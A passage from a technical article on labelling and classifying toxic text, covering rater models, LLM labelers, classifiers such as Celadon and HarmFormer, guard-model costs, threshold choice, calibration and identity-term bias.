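Here pₖ is the probability that rater j gives comment n the grade k on question i, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next grade down. The other terms are:

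- θₙ, the severity of the comment, which is what the researchers want to know;
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question, which is high if only extreme comments get high grades on it;
- αⱼ, the rater's reluctance to give high grades;
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of moving from grade k−1 to grade k.

Kennedy and colleagues call α the rater's "severity", in the sense that an examiner who gives low marks is severe. A severe rater in this model is therefore less likely to call something hateful, though one might expect the opposite.

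For a comment with a severity of 1.5, a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a step with a difficulty of 0, the right-hand side depends on the rater's α. If α is −1, it is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the odds in favour of the higher grade are e², or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If α is 1, it is 0 and the two grades are equally likely. The model therefore predicts that these two raters will often disagree, while still assigning the comment a single severity.

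The software estimates all four terms from the answers alone, by finding the values that make those answers most probable. This works only if different raters grade some of the same comments. If one person rated a batch that nobody else saw, low grades could mean that the comments were mild or that the person was reluctant to give high ones. Each rater therefore received six comments from a shared reference set and twenty others that also went to other raters. The 11,143 raters, all crowd workers in the United States, rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

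The resulting severities had a reliability of 94%, which Kennedy and colleagues interpret as enough to separate five or six levels, fewer than the eight they started with. Answers about genocide and violence, the two highest levels, had a correlation of 0.93, so raters may have seen little difference between them.

Raters therefore need to be consistent, so that the model can estimate and allow for their habits, but they don't need to agree with each other. Kennedy and colleagues point out that agreement would not prove the labels right anyway, because raters can share a prejudice. Their own model is also open to this objection, because if nearly all the raters regard a stereotype as common sense, the model will give it a low severity with great confidence.

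### Asking which comment is worse

*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used best-worst scaling instead of grades. Crowd workers saw four Reddit comments at a time and picked the most offensive and the least offensive. Those two choices order five of the six possible pairs. If a worker picks A as the most offensive and D as the least, then A is more offensive than B, C and D, and B and C are more offensive than D, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

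The dataset has 6,000 comments. Each appeared in eight different sets of four comments, and six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the share of judgements in which people chose it as most offensive, minus the share in which they chose it as least offensive. A comment picked as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 3 times would score (30 − 3) / 48, or about 0.56. Scores run from −1, the most supportive, to 1, the most offensive.

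Comparing comments avoids a problem with grading them individually. After reading many vicious comments, a rater may start to regard a moderately nasty one as acceptable, but can still tell which of two comments is worse. Disagreement is also useful, because if half the raters think comment A is worse than comment B and half think the reverse, the two get similar scores, which is probably correct.

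To check the result, Hada and colleagues randomly split the judgements of each set into two halves, scored all the comments once from each half and compared the scores. Over 100 such splits, the average correlation was 0.88, so another group of similar workers would probably produce much the same ranking. People outside the United States might not, since all the workers lived there. The researchers also rejected workers who gave the expected answer to fewer than 70% of a set of test questions. This keeps out careless people, but it may also have excluded some who honestly saw the comments differently.

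The scores are relative to the other comments in the collection. If Hada and colleagues had added a thousand death threats, annotators would have picked ordinary insults as "most offensive" less often, and the insults' scores would have fallen. A developer who wants to delete everything above a certain level of harm still has to read comments along the scale to choose a cutoff. The Rasch approach has an advantage here because its questions refer to recognisable things such as calls for violence.

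### Who the raters are

Both methods depend on who makes the judgements. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, studied this at Google and Jigsaw with three groups of raters in the United States. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the third, a control group, as neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had picked two-thirds of the comments for mentioning one of the two identities.

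The average differences were small. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, the control group would call about 9.6% toxic. The control group and the African American group did not differ significantly on toxicity, but the control group was slightly more likely to call a comment an insult. The largest gap was for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group.

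The groups disagreed more on individual comments than these averages suggest, and in both directions. For about 12% of comments, the control group's average toxicity rating differed from that of either specialised group by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched exactly.

Some of that 12% must be chance, because two groups of five people with the same background would also sometimes differ by a full point. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 0.9, this would happen roughly one time in ten. Goyal and colleagues had no second control group, so they couldn't measure how often it really happened. The statistical tests support an effect of identity, but a modest one on average, and we can't tell from the study how many individual labels it changed.

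Age may matter as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, recruited 66 Chinese participants aged 13 to 21 and collected 5,092 messages that they found toxic but adults had judged harmless. The participants supplied 1,794 of these from their own experience online. The other 3,298 came from public datasets, from which each participant read 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless. If everyone finished the task, the participants found about one in six of those texts toxic.

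The participants also graded the risk of each message. A low-risk message might make a young person uncomfortable but was unlikely to do harm, a medium-risk message could do harm if repeated, and a high-risk message was dangerous. They graded 60% of the messages as low, 33% as medium and 7% as high. Older participants and young women tended to give higher grades. However, Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average.

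The grade also depended on who sent the message. Participants were less likely to call a remark toxic if it came from a friend or partner than from a stranger. But when they did find such a remark toxic, they tended to consider it riskier, especially if it came from a family member. A classifier that receives only the text can't take the sender into account.

Li and colleagues deliberately collected messages that adults had judged harmless, so their dataset doesn't show how often adults object to messages that young people accept. It also doesn't separate the effect of age from ordinary variation between individuals, since a single adult reading the same public texts would surely have objected to some of them too. The study does establish that labels from adults miss many messages that at least some young people find hurtful.

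### Language models as raters

Language models now assign many of the severity labels. Arnett and colleagues couldn't afford to pay people to check two million passages, and preferred not to expose them to so much unpleasant material. They graded a small baseline themselves and used it to choose a model for the rest. The baseline has 15 passages according to the paper, though 17 appear in its appendix. All of them come from American newspapers, while the full collection has texts in nine languages. None has a grade above 0 for religion or ability, so the researchers chose their model without any human-graded examples of prejudice against religious groups or disabled people.

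The published human grades don't always follow the rubric. An exercise column that tells women how to stay slender gets a 3 for gender, the grade for overt hatred. An article about labour in the American South gets a 2 for race, although the accompanying explanation calls the article's description objective, which should mean a 0. A news story about a fight between Native Americans and shopkeepers gets a 0 for origin in one appendix and a 2 in another. Three passages have an explanation about an outdated word for Chinese men, but none of them contains the word. Some of these may be copying errors in the appendix, but they make it hard to know what standard the models had to meet.

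Arnett and colleagues tested three models. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to grade lower than the human raters. Claude 3 Haiku often graded higher and was the most likely to refuse to answer. Adding worked examples to the instructions tended to raise the models' grades. The team chose Llama 3.1, which they found closest to the human grades and which other researchers can download and run. The paper gives detailed comparisons for only two passages. For the article about the South, Llama matched the human grades exactly when given no worked examples. For the story about the fight, the human grades were 2 for origin and 0 for everything else, while Llama gave 3 for race, 3 for origin and 2 for violence.

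The instructions may have affected the grades in other ways. For each dimension, the model had to give its grade before its reasons. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reasons could not influence the grade. The instructions also asked what made the text discriminatory, which assumes that the text was discriminatory. They told the model to ignore vulgar language and look for implied bias, and the human raters disregarded slurs for the same reason. This helps with old newspapers, where an offensive word may have been the ordinary term, but a passage that expresses hatred mainly through slurs could get too low a grade.

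Instructions that work for one model can fail with another. Mendu and colleagues refined their instructions for GPT-4 Omni, which then found 79% of the toxic pages in their expert-labelled test set. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 found 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Readers therefore learn little from being told that a language model labelled the data unless they also know which model it was and have its full instructions.

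Grading seems to be harder than flagging. Li and colleagues tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025 could match the young people's risk grades. GPT-4o did best with simple instructions, matching 55% of the grades, while Llama 3.1 matched 27%. Since 60% of the messages in the dataset were low risk, a program that always answered "low" would probably have beaten all five. Giving the models the young person's age and gender helped them detect toxicity but made some of them exaggerate the risk. Further training on the young people's grades raised the accuracy of one model, GLM-4, from 30% to 59%.

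These models are now old, but Yue and Vance found a systematic error in much newer ones. They compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with the majority of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater, compared with the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

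All seven language models in the study made this kind of error to some degree. It may come from a reasonable association, since personal insults like "You are an idiot" usually address someone. The young people in Li and colleagues' study were also more likely to object to messages containing "you". But the models exaggerate the association, which can produce false findings. Replies deeper in a conversation address other people more often, so toxicity as labeled by Haiku rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, although it falls slightly in the human labels. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.

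A model's labels can closely match people's and still have such a bias. On a smaller sample, Haiku's labels matched the crowd's better than those of Google's Gemma 3 when both models flagged the same number of comments. Yet Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising in deeper replies, while Gemma's correctly showed it falling. A false trend like this depends on where the errors are, which overall agreement doesn't measure. A baseline of 15 newspaper passages would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

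Yue and Vance propose having people label a random sample, drawn with known selection probabilities, and using those labels to correct the model's totals. In their simulations, about a thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false trend. The method helps researchers measure how much toxicity a collection contains, but it is less useful to developers filtering training data because it leaves errors in the labels on individual texts.

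### When averaging is justified

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label by averaging or by majority vote. Raters disagree so often that this step affects most labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments. Raters who all agreed that a comment was toxic could still disagree about whether it was a threat or an insult.

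Averaging works well against random errors, such as misreading a comment or pressing the wrong button when tired, because they tend to cancel out. Yue and Vance calculated how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The figure was 2.39 times with the majority vote of all available raters, but only 1.63 times with one randomly chosen rater per comment, presumably because individual errors blurred the pattern. Someone who used single ratings out of respect for individual opinion would have badly underestimated how toxicity spreads.

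The case for averaging ratings is weaker when the same kinds of people disagree about the same kinds of text. Suppose ten people grade a remark about Catholics from 0 to 3. The two Catholics give it a 3 and the other eight give it a 0, so the average is 0.6 and the majority finds it harmless. A second remark gets a 1 from six people and a 0 from four, so its average is also 0.6, although nobody thinks it is serious. The averages don't show that the first remark badly offended the people it was about. Collecting more ratings from the same population would make the average more precise but wouldn't recover that information.

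A Rasch model solves only part of this problem. It can account for a rater who gives low grades to everything, but it has only one α per rater. If Catholic raters grade most insults like everyone else but grade insults to Catholics a full grade higher, a single α can't represent the pattern. The model would treat much of the difference as random error.

The studies of rater identity don't settle how often this happens. Goyal and colleagues found small average differences between groups, and the larger disagreements they found on individual comments are partly due to chance. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* provides stronger evidence that raters disagree systematically, because adjusting Perspective to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average, and the adjustment would have helped little if the disagreement were only random error. Averaging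 ratings therefore seems justified for estimating what a particular population of raters would usually say, but not for estimating how serious a remark is to the people it targets.

Averaging labels from several language models is risky because a vote can remove mistakes that the models make independently, but not mistakes they share. All seven models that Yue and Vance tested, for example, were too suspicious of the word "you". Still, the Qwen Team took preliminary labels for Qwen3Guard from a vote among several versions of its own Qwen models, and found that they matched a small set of human labels well, with an F1 above 0.9.

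Keeping the individual ratings is easy. Hada et al. and Goyal et al. both published theirs, so other researchers can recalculate the labels with a different rule or check whether the two people who gave a remark a 3 had something in common.

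## From labels to a working classifier and a threshold

Once a collection has severity labels, a developer can use them to train a classifier that predicts the severity of unlabeled texts. Arnett and colleagues did this in 2024 with the labels that Llama 3.1 had given to passages in ToxicCommons. Their classifier, Celadon, is a useful example because they published its loss function, training code and full error tables.

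They built Celadon because Llama was too slow. On an Nvidia H100, a processor designed for AI, Llama took 205 minutes to grade 100,000 texts and Celadon took 5. At those speeds, one processor would need nearly four years to grade a billion texts with Llama and about five weeks with Celadon. The ToxicCommons passages come from a much larger collection, which *Common Corpus* (2025) describes. The collection's developers ran Celadon over it before they released it.

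### How Celadon grades a passage

Celadon starts from DeBERTa-v3-small, a small language model that had already learned general patterns of language. DeBERTa is an encoder, a type of model that processes a whole passage at once and produces a list of numbers representing its content, rather than generating text. According to *Detoxifying the Commons*, the developers' summary of the project, Celadon has about 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the version of Llama that supplied the labels has 8 billion.

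The encoder feeds five output heads, one each for race and origin, gender, religion, ability and violence. Each head multiplies the encoder's numbers by its own weights and adds the results into four totals, one for each grade from 0 to 3. The softmax function then converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. For "Catholics can't think for themselves", the religion head might return probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.10. The sample code in PleIAs' *Celadon Toxicity Classifier* picks the grade with the highest probability, which would be 2.

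Most passages in ToxicCommons have a 0 on every dimension. Arnett and colleagues therefore kept only as many of these passages as there were passages with at least one higher grade, which left 640,808 texts for training. Some grades were still very rare, such as a 3 for ability, which only 325 of the training texts have.

### The loss and the class weights

During training, the software compares each head's probabilities with Llama's grade and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set. The loss for one head is:

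L = −Σᵢ wᵢ · yᵢ · log(ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the probability the head gives grade i, and wᵢ is the weight of that grade. The label yᵢ is 1 for Llama's grade and 0 for the other three, so only the term for Llama's grade adds to the loss. If Llama gave the sentence about Catholics a 2, the loss is −w₂ log(0.55), or about 0.6 times w₂. If the head had given grade 2 a probability of 0.05, the loss would be about 3 times w₂.

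This formula treats the grades as four unrelated categories. Suppose the right grade is 3 and the head gives it a probability of 0.1. The loss is the same whether the other 0.9 goes to grade 2 or to grade 0, although grading overt hatred as harmless is a much worse mistake. The published loss therefore ignores the order of the grades, even though Weights & Biases describes Celadon as performing ordinal regression, which takes that order into account.

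Arnett and colleagues update the weights from the classifier's own mistakes:

wᵢ = C · log(1 + Eᵢ) / Σₖ log(1 + Eₖ)

C is the number of grades, which is 4. Eᵢ is the number of mistakes involving grade i, counting both texts of grade i classified as another grade and texts of other grades classified as i. Grades with more mistakes get larger weights, so they count more in training. The logarithm keeps the weights from growing too far apart.

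*Common Corpus* presents the weighting as a way to handle the imbalance between common and rare grades. But the rule uses the number of mistakes, and a grade with few texts can't have many. The table applies the rule to Celadon's test-set mistakes in the ability category.

| Grade for ability | Texts with this grade | Mistakes | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130,617 | 1,909 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2,044 | 1,663 | 1.21 |
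| 2 | 561 | 422 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 76 | 34 | 0.58 |

The rarest and most serious grade gets the lowest weight. The weights during training will have differed from these, since they depended on the mistakes at each stage, but the rule has the same tendency throughout. A common alternative is to weight each grade by the inverse of its frequency. For ability, this would make a text with a 3 count about 1,900 times as much as a text with a 0, which could make training unstable. That is a reason to limit the differences in weight, but not to give the rarest grade less weight than the most common one.

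### Why accuracy misleads

In the training data, 97.9% of texts are labeled 0 for ability, so a program that always answered 0 would be 97.9% accurate. On the test set, that program would be 98.0% accurate for ability, and Celadon is only slightly better at 98.5%.

Arnett and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a "weighted accuracy" without giving its formula. Their error tables show that it is the plain average of the recall for the four grades. For ability, Celadon agrees with Llama on 99.3% of the texts Llama graded 0, 57.4% of the 1s, 57.6% of the 2s and 64.5% of the 3s. The average is 69.7%, compared with 25% for a classifier that always answers 0.

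The paper's five results tables all have the heading "Race/Origin-Based Discrimination Results", though only one is about race. Recalculating the accuracies from the error tables shows that they cover race, gender, religion, ability and violence, in that order. The next table uses the corrected headings. Its last column gives the share of texts graded 1 to 3 by Llama that Celadon graded 0.

| Dimension | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Celadon's accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Missed entirely |
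|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 92.0% | 95.1% | 73.4% | 23% |
| Gender | 93.3% | 95.5% | 71.4% | 25% |
| Religion | 89.9% | 93.1% | 72.9% | 16% |
| Ability | 98.0% | 98.5% | 69.7% | 38% |
| Violence | 62.6% | 79.9% | 74.5% | 10% |

Celadon is most accurate on the ability category, but it also misses the most there (1,031 of 2,681 texts). It is least accurate on violence, where it misses the fewest.

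Arnett and colleagues say that when Celadon is wrong, its grade is usually one too low. This is true for violence but not for race, where its most common mistake on texts graded 3 is to grade them 0. It did this for 544 of 2,565 such texts, or 21%. A loss that ignores the order of the grades doesn't penalize this mistake any more than grading the text 2.

All these figures measure agreement with Llama, because Llama also produced the test labels. If Llama grades a harmless passage as hateful, a correct grade from Celadon counts as an error. In one published example, Llama gives a 3 for violence to a passage about police racing to stop a terrorist attack, although the rubric reserves that grade for texts that promote violence. The passage mentions social media, so it can't come from an old newspaper. A language model probably wrote it, perhaps the one the team used to correct scanning errors.

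*Common Corpus* describes Celadon's performance as comparable to Llama's. A test that uses Llama's labels as the answer key can't establish this, because Llama would automatically get a perfect score. Weights & Biases provides some outside evidence by comparing classifiers on two collections of modern texts that people had labelled. OpenAI's moderation service did best on every measure, and Celadon had the second-best recall and F1. Celadon was also the only downloadable model in the comparison that ran reasonably fast on an ordinary processor. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of Celadon's accuracy on the old books and newspapers it was built for.

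### HarmFormer and whole web pages

Celadon can process at most 512 tokens (word fragments), and many web pages are longer. (The paper gives the limit in characters, apparently by mistake.) Mendu and colleagues built HarmFormer on Longformer, an encoder designed for long documents, and set its limit at 1,024 tokens. It has 149 million parameters and five heads, each of which classifies a page as Safe, Topical or Toxic for one harm. They trained it on 253,000 pages labeled by GPT-4 Omni and tested it on about 14,000 more.

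The choice of encoder mattered much less than the training data. HateBERT, an older model for detecting abusive language, had an F1 of 0.39 on the test pages before further training and 0.81 after further training on the new labels. Longformer reached 0.83 with the same 512-token limit, and doubling the limit raised its F1 to 0.85.

The table shows how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4 Omni's Toxic labels for each harm. The last column shows how well GPT-4 Omni matched the two experts on their 491 pages.

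| Harm | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall | HarmFormer F1 | GPT-4 Omni F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ideological harm | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Any of the five | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

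HarmFormer misses more than half of the pages labelled toxic for hate and violence, and about four in ten of the pages it flags for this harm are false positives. Most of these are news reports of hatred or violence. A racist speech and a newspaper report of it can share most of their words, whereas pornography tends to have a distinctive vocabulary. GPT-4 Omni makes the same mistake, so HarmFormer learned to flag news from some of its training labels.

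The overall F1 of 0.85 doesn't show this weakness because a page counts as correctly flagged even if the wrong head flagged it. The score is also higher because pages with sexual content, the easiest harm to detect, are the most common toxic pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer's labels closely match GPT-4 Omni's, but GPT-4 Omni's labels matched the experts' much less closely. HarmFormer may therefore have learned GPT-4 Omni's mistakes, though the experts labelled only 12 toxic pages of this kind, too few for a firm conclusion.

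Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published with its own labels. HarmFormer reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for Perspective and at most 0.70 for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4 Omni with the full instructions reached 0.80, so the smaller classifier was again faster but less accurate.

### What guard models cost

Most guard models generate their output one token at a time, which is slow. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, present an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that processes the names of the harms together with the text and scores the text for every harm in one pass. They work for Fastino Labs, which released the model. The table gives some of their results for user prompts and model responses, and the time each model took to classify texts of 64 and 1,024 tokens.

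| Model | Parameters | F1, prompts | F1, responses | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 0.877 | 0.827 | 26 to 73 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.887 | 0.841 | 426 to 486 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.825 | 0.708 | not measured |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 0.696 | 0.665 | 85 to 314 |

The largest model is the least accurate. It is faster than Qwen3Guard because it answers with a single "Yes" or "No".

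The comparison may make GLiGuard look better than it is. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their figures as macro-averaged F1, which normally means the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones. But their figures for another model, WildGuard, are identical to those that *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports as F1 for harmful texts alone. If the team calculated GLiGuard's results differently, the columns aren't strictly comparable.

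Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which makes them slower still. Na tested whether the reasoning helps by training the same small Llama model twice on the same data, with and without it. The average F1 was 0.814 both times. When Na had a published reasoning guard generate its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of texts, so the verdict was apparently determined before the reasoning began. Na's own encoder, LeanGuard, reached 0.829 with about a hundredth of the computation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for chatbot responses, with verdicts that were more accurate and about 150 times faster, although the faster guard flagged too many harmless images. Na's tests mostly involve short texts and simple questions, so reasoning may still help with a long policy full of exceptions.

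Na also replaced 30% of LeanGuard's training labels with wrong ones at random, and F1 fell only from 0.830 to 0.806. This is good news for anyone who trains on cheap labels, but a language model's mistakes often aren't random. If the language model consistently labels news about racism as racist, the classifier will learn to do the same.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) recommends an encoder for routine texts and a larger guard for uncertain ones, since large guards still do better on ambiguous cases and on some languages. *GMP* (2026) similarly found that, among general models from 2025, GPT-5 was one of the most accurate moderators, but cheaper models could handle most routine content. If the large guard costs 100 times as much per text as the encoder and receives 5% of texts, the combination costs 6 times as much as the encoder alone, compared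 with 100 times for running the guard on every text. This works only if the encoder's score shows when it is likely to be wrong, because texts it misclassifies with high confidence are not passed to the guard.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to filter 1,000,000 web pages, of which 30,000 (3%) are toxic and 970,000 are harmless. A classifier with 81% recall, the same as HarmFormer's, would catch 24,300 of the toxic pages and miss 5,700. The table compares two assumed false positive rates.

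| False positive rate | Toxic pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24,300 | 9,700 | 24,300 / 34,000 ≈ 71% |
| 3% | 24,300 | 29,100 | 24,300 / 53,400 ≈ 46% |

A difference of two percentage points turns a filter that is mostly right into one that deletes more harmless pages than toxic ones. The general formula, for recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, is:

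precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The example keeps recall fixed to show the effect of false positives, but in practice a higher threshold also lowers recall, sometimes by a lot. When Na set the thresholds so that each model flagged 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores at the usual threshold were almost equal. The reasoning guard gives most texts a score very close to 0 or 1, so a threshold can't easily separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones. At these rates, LeanGuard would have a precision of about 58% on the million pages and miss 16,560 harmful ones.

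The right threshold also depends on the length of the text. Mendu and colleagues split long pages into pieces, scored each piece with Perspective, and used the highest score for the page. If each harmless piece has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a harmless page with ten pieces has nearly a 10% chance of being flagged. A threshold chosen for comments will therefore flag too many articles.

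PleIAs' sample code for Celadon sets no threshold of this sort and takes the most probable grade. Suppose a head gives grade 0 a probability of 0.40 and the other three grades 0.20 each. The text gets a 0, even though the total probability of some prejudice is 0.60. Weights & Biases lets users adjust cut-offs, but these apply to the grades, so they can't correct this. A developer could instead add up the probabilities of grades 1 to 3 and set a threshold for the sum.

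### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

HarmFormer's precision of 0.88 was measured on a test set from which Mendu and colleagues had removed most of the safe pages. If 3% of pages on the open web are toxic and recall stays at 81%, HarmFormer would need a false positive rate of about 0.34% to reach the same precision there.

Real base rates are low, and those for individual harms are lower still. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of pages in Common Crawl are toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two cleaned subsets of Common Crawl. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of pages are toxic in the hate and violence category. At 0.3%, a million pages would include 3,000 such pages. With HarmFormer's recall of 44% for this harm and a false positive rate of 1%, a filter would catch 1,320 of them along with 9,970 harmless pages, so its precision would be 12%. The base rates are uncertain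 because GPT-4 Omni labelled the pages. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless pages, those errors would account for about a quarter of Common Crawl's 4.1%.

Chatbot traffic can contain even less. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models and hateful threats in 0.017%. Random sampling would supply hardly any examples to train on, so they also selected texts to which their current model gave high or uncertain scores. This found up to 22 times as many harmful texts as random sampling did. The method works well for training sets, but a test set collected in the same way would greatly overstate precision.

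*ToxiFrench* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took both its training and test comments from French forums, but only 4% of the training set was toxic, compared with 50% of the test set. GPT-4o-mini classified 87% of the test comments correctly. If its error rate is the same for toxic and harmless comments, its precision is 87% on the test set but would be about 22% in a collection that is 4% toxic.

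Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured how much classifiers' performance drops on real posts. They had people label 240,000 tweets, randomly sampled from all those posted on one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Publicly available classifiers' average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 87% on purpose-written test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9% on the random tweets.

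Part of this drop comes from the lower base rate, which reduces average precision even if the classifier works equally well. Ranking the tweets at random would score about 0.7%, so 9% is much better than chance. The random tweets were also harder to classify because they contained far more offensive posts than hateful ones. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful.

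### When a score is a probability

If a developer thinks that keeping a toxic page is nine times as bad as deleting a harmless one, it makes sense to delete any page with more than a one in ten chance of being toxic. To apply this rule, the developer needs a calibrated classifier, meaning one whose scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are toxic.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models using expected calibration error. They sorted the verdicts into groups by how confident the model was, calculated the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

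ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of texts in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to 60 texts and classifies 80% of them correctly, and assigns 65% confidence to 40 others and classifies 60% of those correctly. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

The lowest average error among the nine models was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Most were overconfident, with many verdicts above 90% confidence. A model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 but a calibration error of 35%. These models are two years old, but Na's reasoning guard also gave very confident scores.

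Developers can reduce the error without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before softmax, which makes its probabilities less extreme. Developers choose the constant using labelled examples. The method worked well for responses. For a model with two possible verdicts, temperature scaling doesn't change how texts rank by score, so it makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

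Calibration holds only for a particular mix of texts. Even if a Perspective score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic collection that Hartmann and colleagues describe, it would mean something else where toxic text is rare. For a score s from an even split and a true base rate b, the probability becomes:

p = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)·(1 − b))

If 3% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.194), or about 11%. A text would need a score of 0.97 to have a 50% chance of being toxic. The formula assumes that the texts differ from the balanced collection only in the proportions of toxic and harmless texts. Old newspapers or texts in another language would break that assumption. A score that is calibrated overall can also be wrong for texts about a particular group.

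Labeling a random sample from the collection the developer wants to filter is safer. Measuring precision takes fairly few labels. If precision is around 71%, checking 500 flagged pages will estimate it to within about four percentage points. Recall is harder to measure, because the missed pages are scattered among all the pages the classifier didn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 pages would contain only about 30 toxic ones, so an estimated recall of 81% could easily be wrong by 14 points in either direction.

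## Harmless text that is flagged, and whose it is

An early toxicity classifier built by Jigsaw gave a high score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw reported the mistake in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017) and traced it to the classifier's training data.

### How an identity word becomes evidence

The classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, the toxic share of comments containing "gay" was:

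0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer" and 11% for "black". A classifier that raises its score whenever a comment contains "gay" will therefore be right more often than not during training. It could learn to distinguish the word's use as an insult from its use as a description, but it would need enough harmless examples that always raising the score caused many errors, and there were fewer than 300. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short sentence containing "gay" shared two features with them and was more likely to be flagged than a long one.

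News comments show a similar imbalance. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Civil Comments dataset, in which 8% of comments count as toxic. The share was 28% for comments that mention homosexuality, 21% for transgender people and 14% for women. It was 23% for comments that mention heterosexuality, probably because people seldom mention it outside arguments about sexuality.

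Later classifiers learned the same shortcut. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, which gave a score of 0.88 to "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." They then listed the 400 words that raised its scores most. One expert judged that 72 of these words referred to a protected characteristic such as race or religion, and a second expert counted 66. Some may be slurs, which should raise the score. Only nine of the 400 words were on a list of 51 identity terms from earlier research, so a developer who tested only the usual terms would have missed most of the words that referred to protected characteristics.

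Similarly, if raters call posts in African-American English toxic more often than equivalent posts in standard English, the classifier will learn to treat the dialect's spellings and grammar as signs of toxicity. This error is harder to detect than the one with "gay" because the labels themselves may be wrong, and a test set labelled by the same raters would then count the classifier's false positives as correct. In the "gay" case, the Wikipedia labels may have been correct, with the classifier generalising too far from them.

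### Measuring the difference between groups

The simplest measure is the false positive gap, which is the false positive rate for texts about one group minus the rate for other texts. It describes what happens to people's writing at a particular threshold, but the gap at 0.5 may be very different from the gap at 0.9. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps for all the identity words they tested, ignoring the sign:

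Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate for all test sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing the word t. If the overall rate is 10%, a word with a rate of 15% and a word with a rate of 5% each add five points to the total, so the total doesn't show which word has the higher rate.

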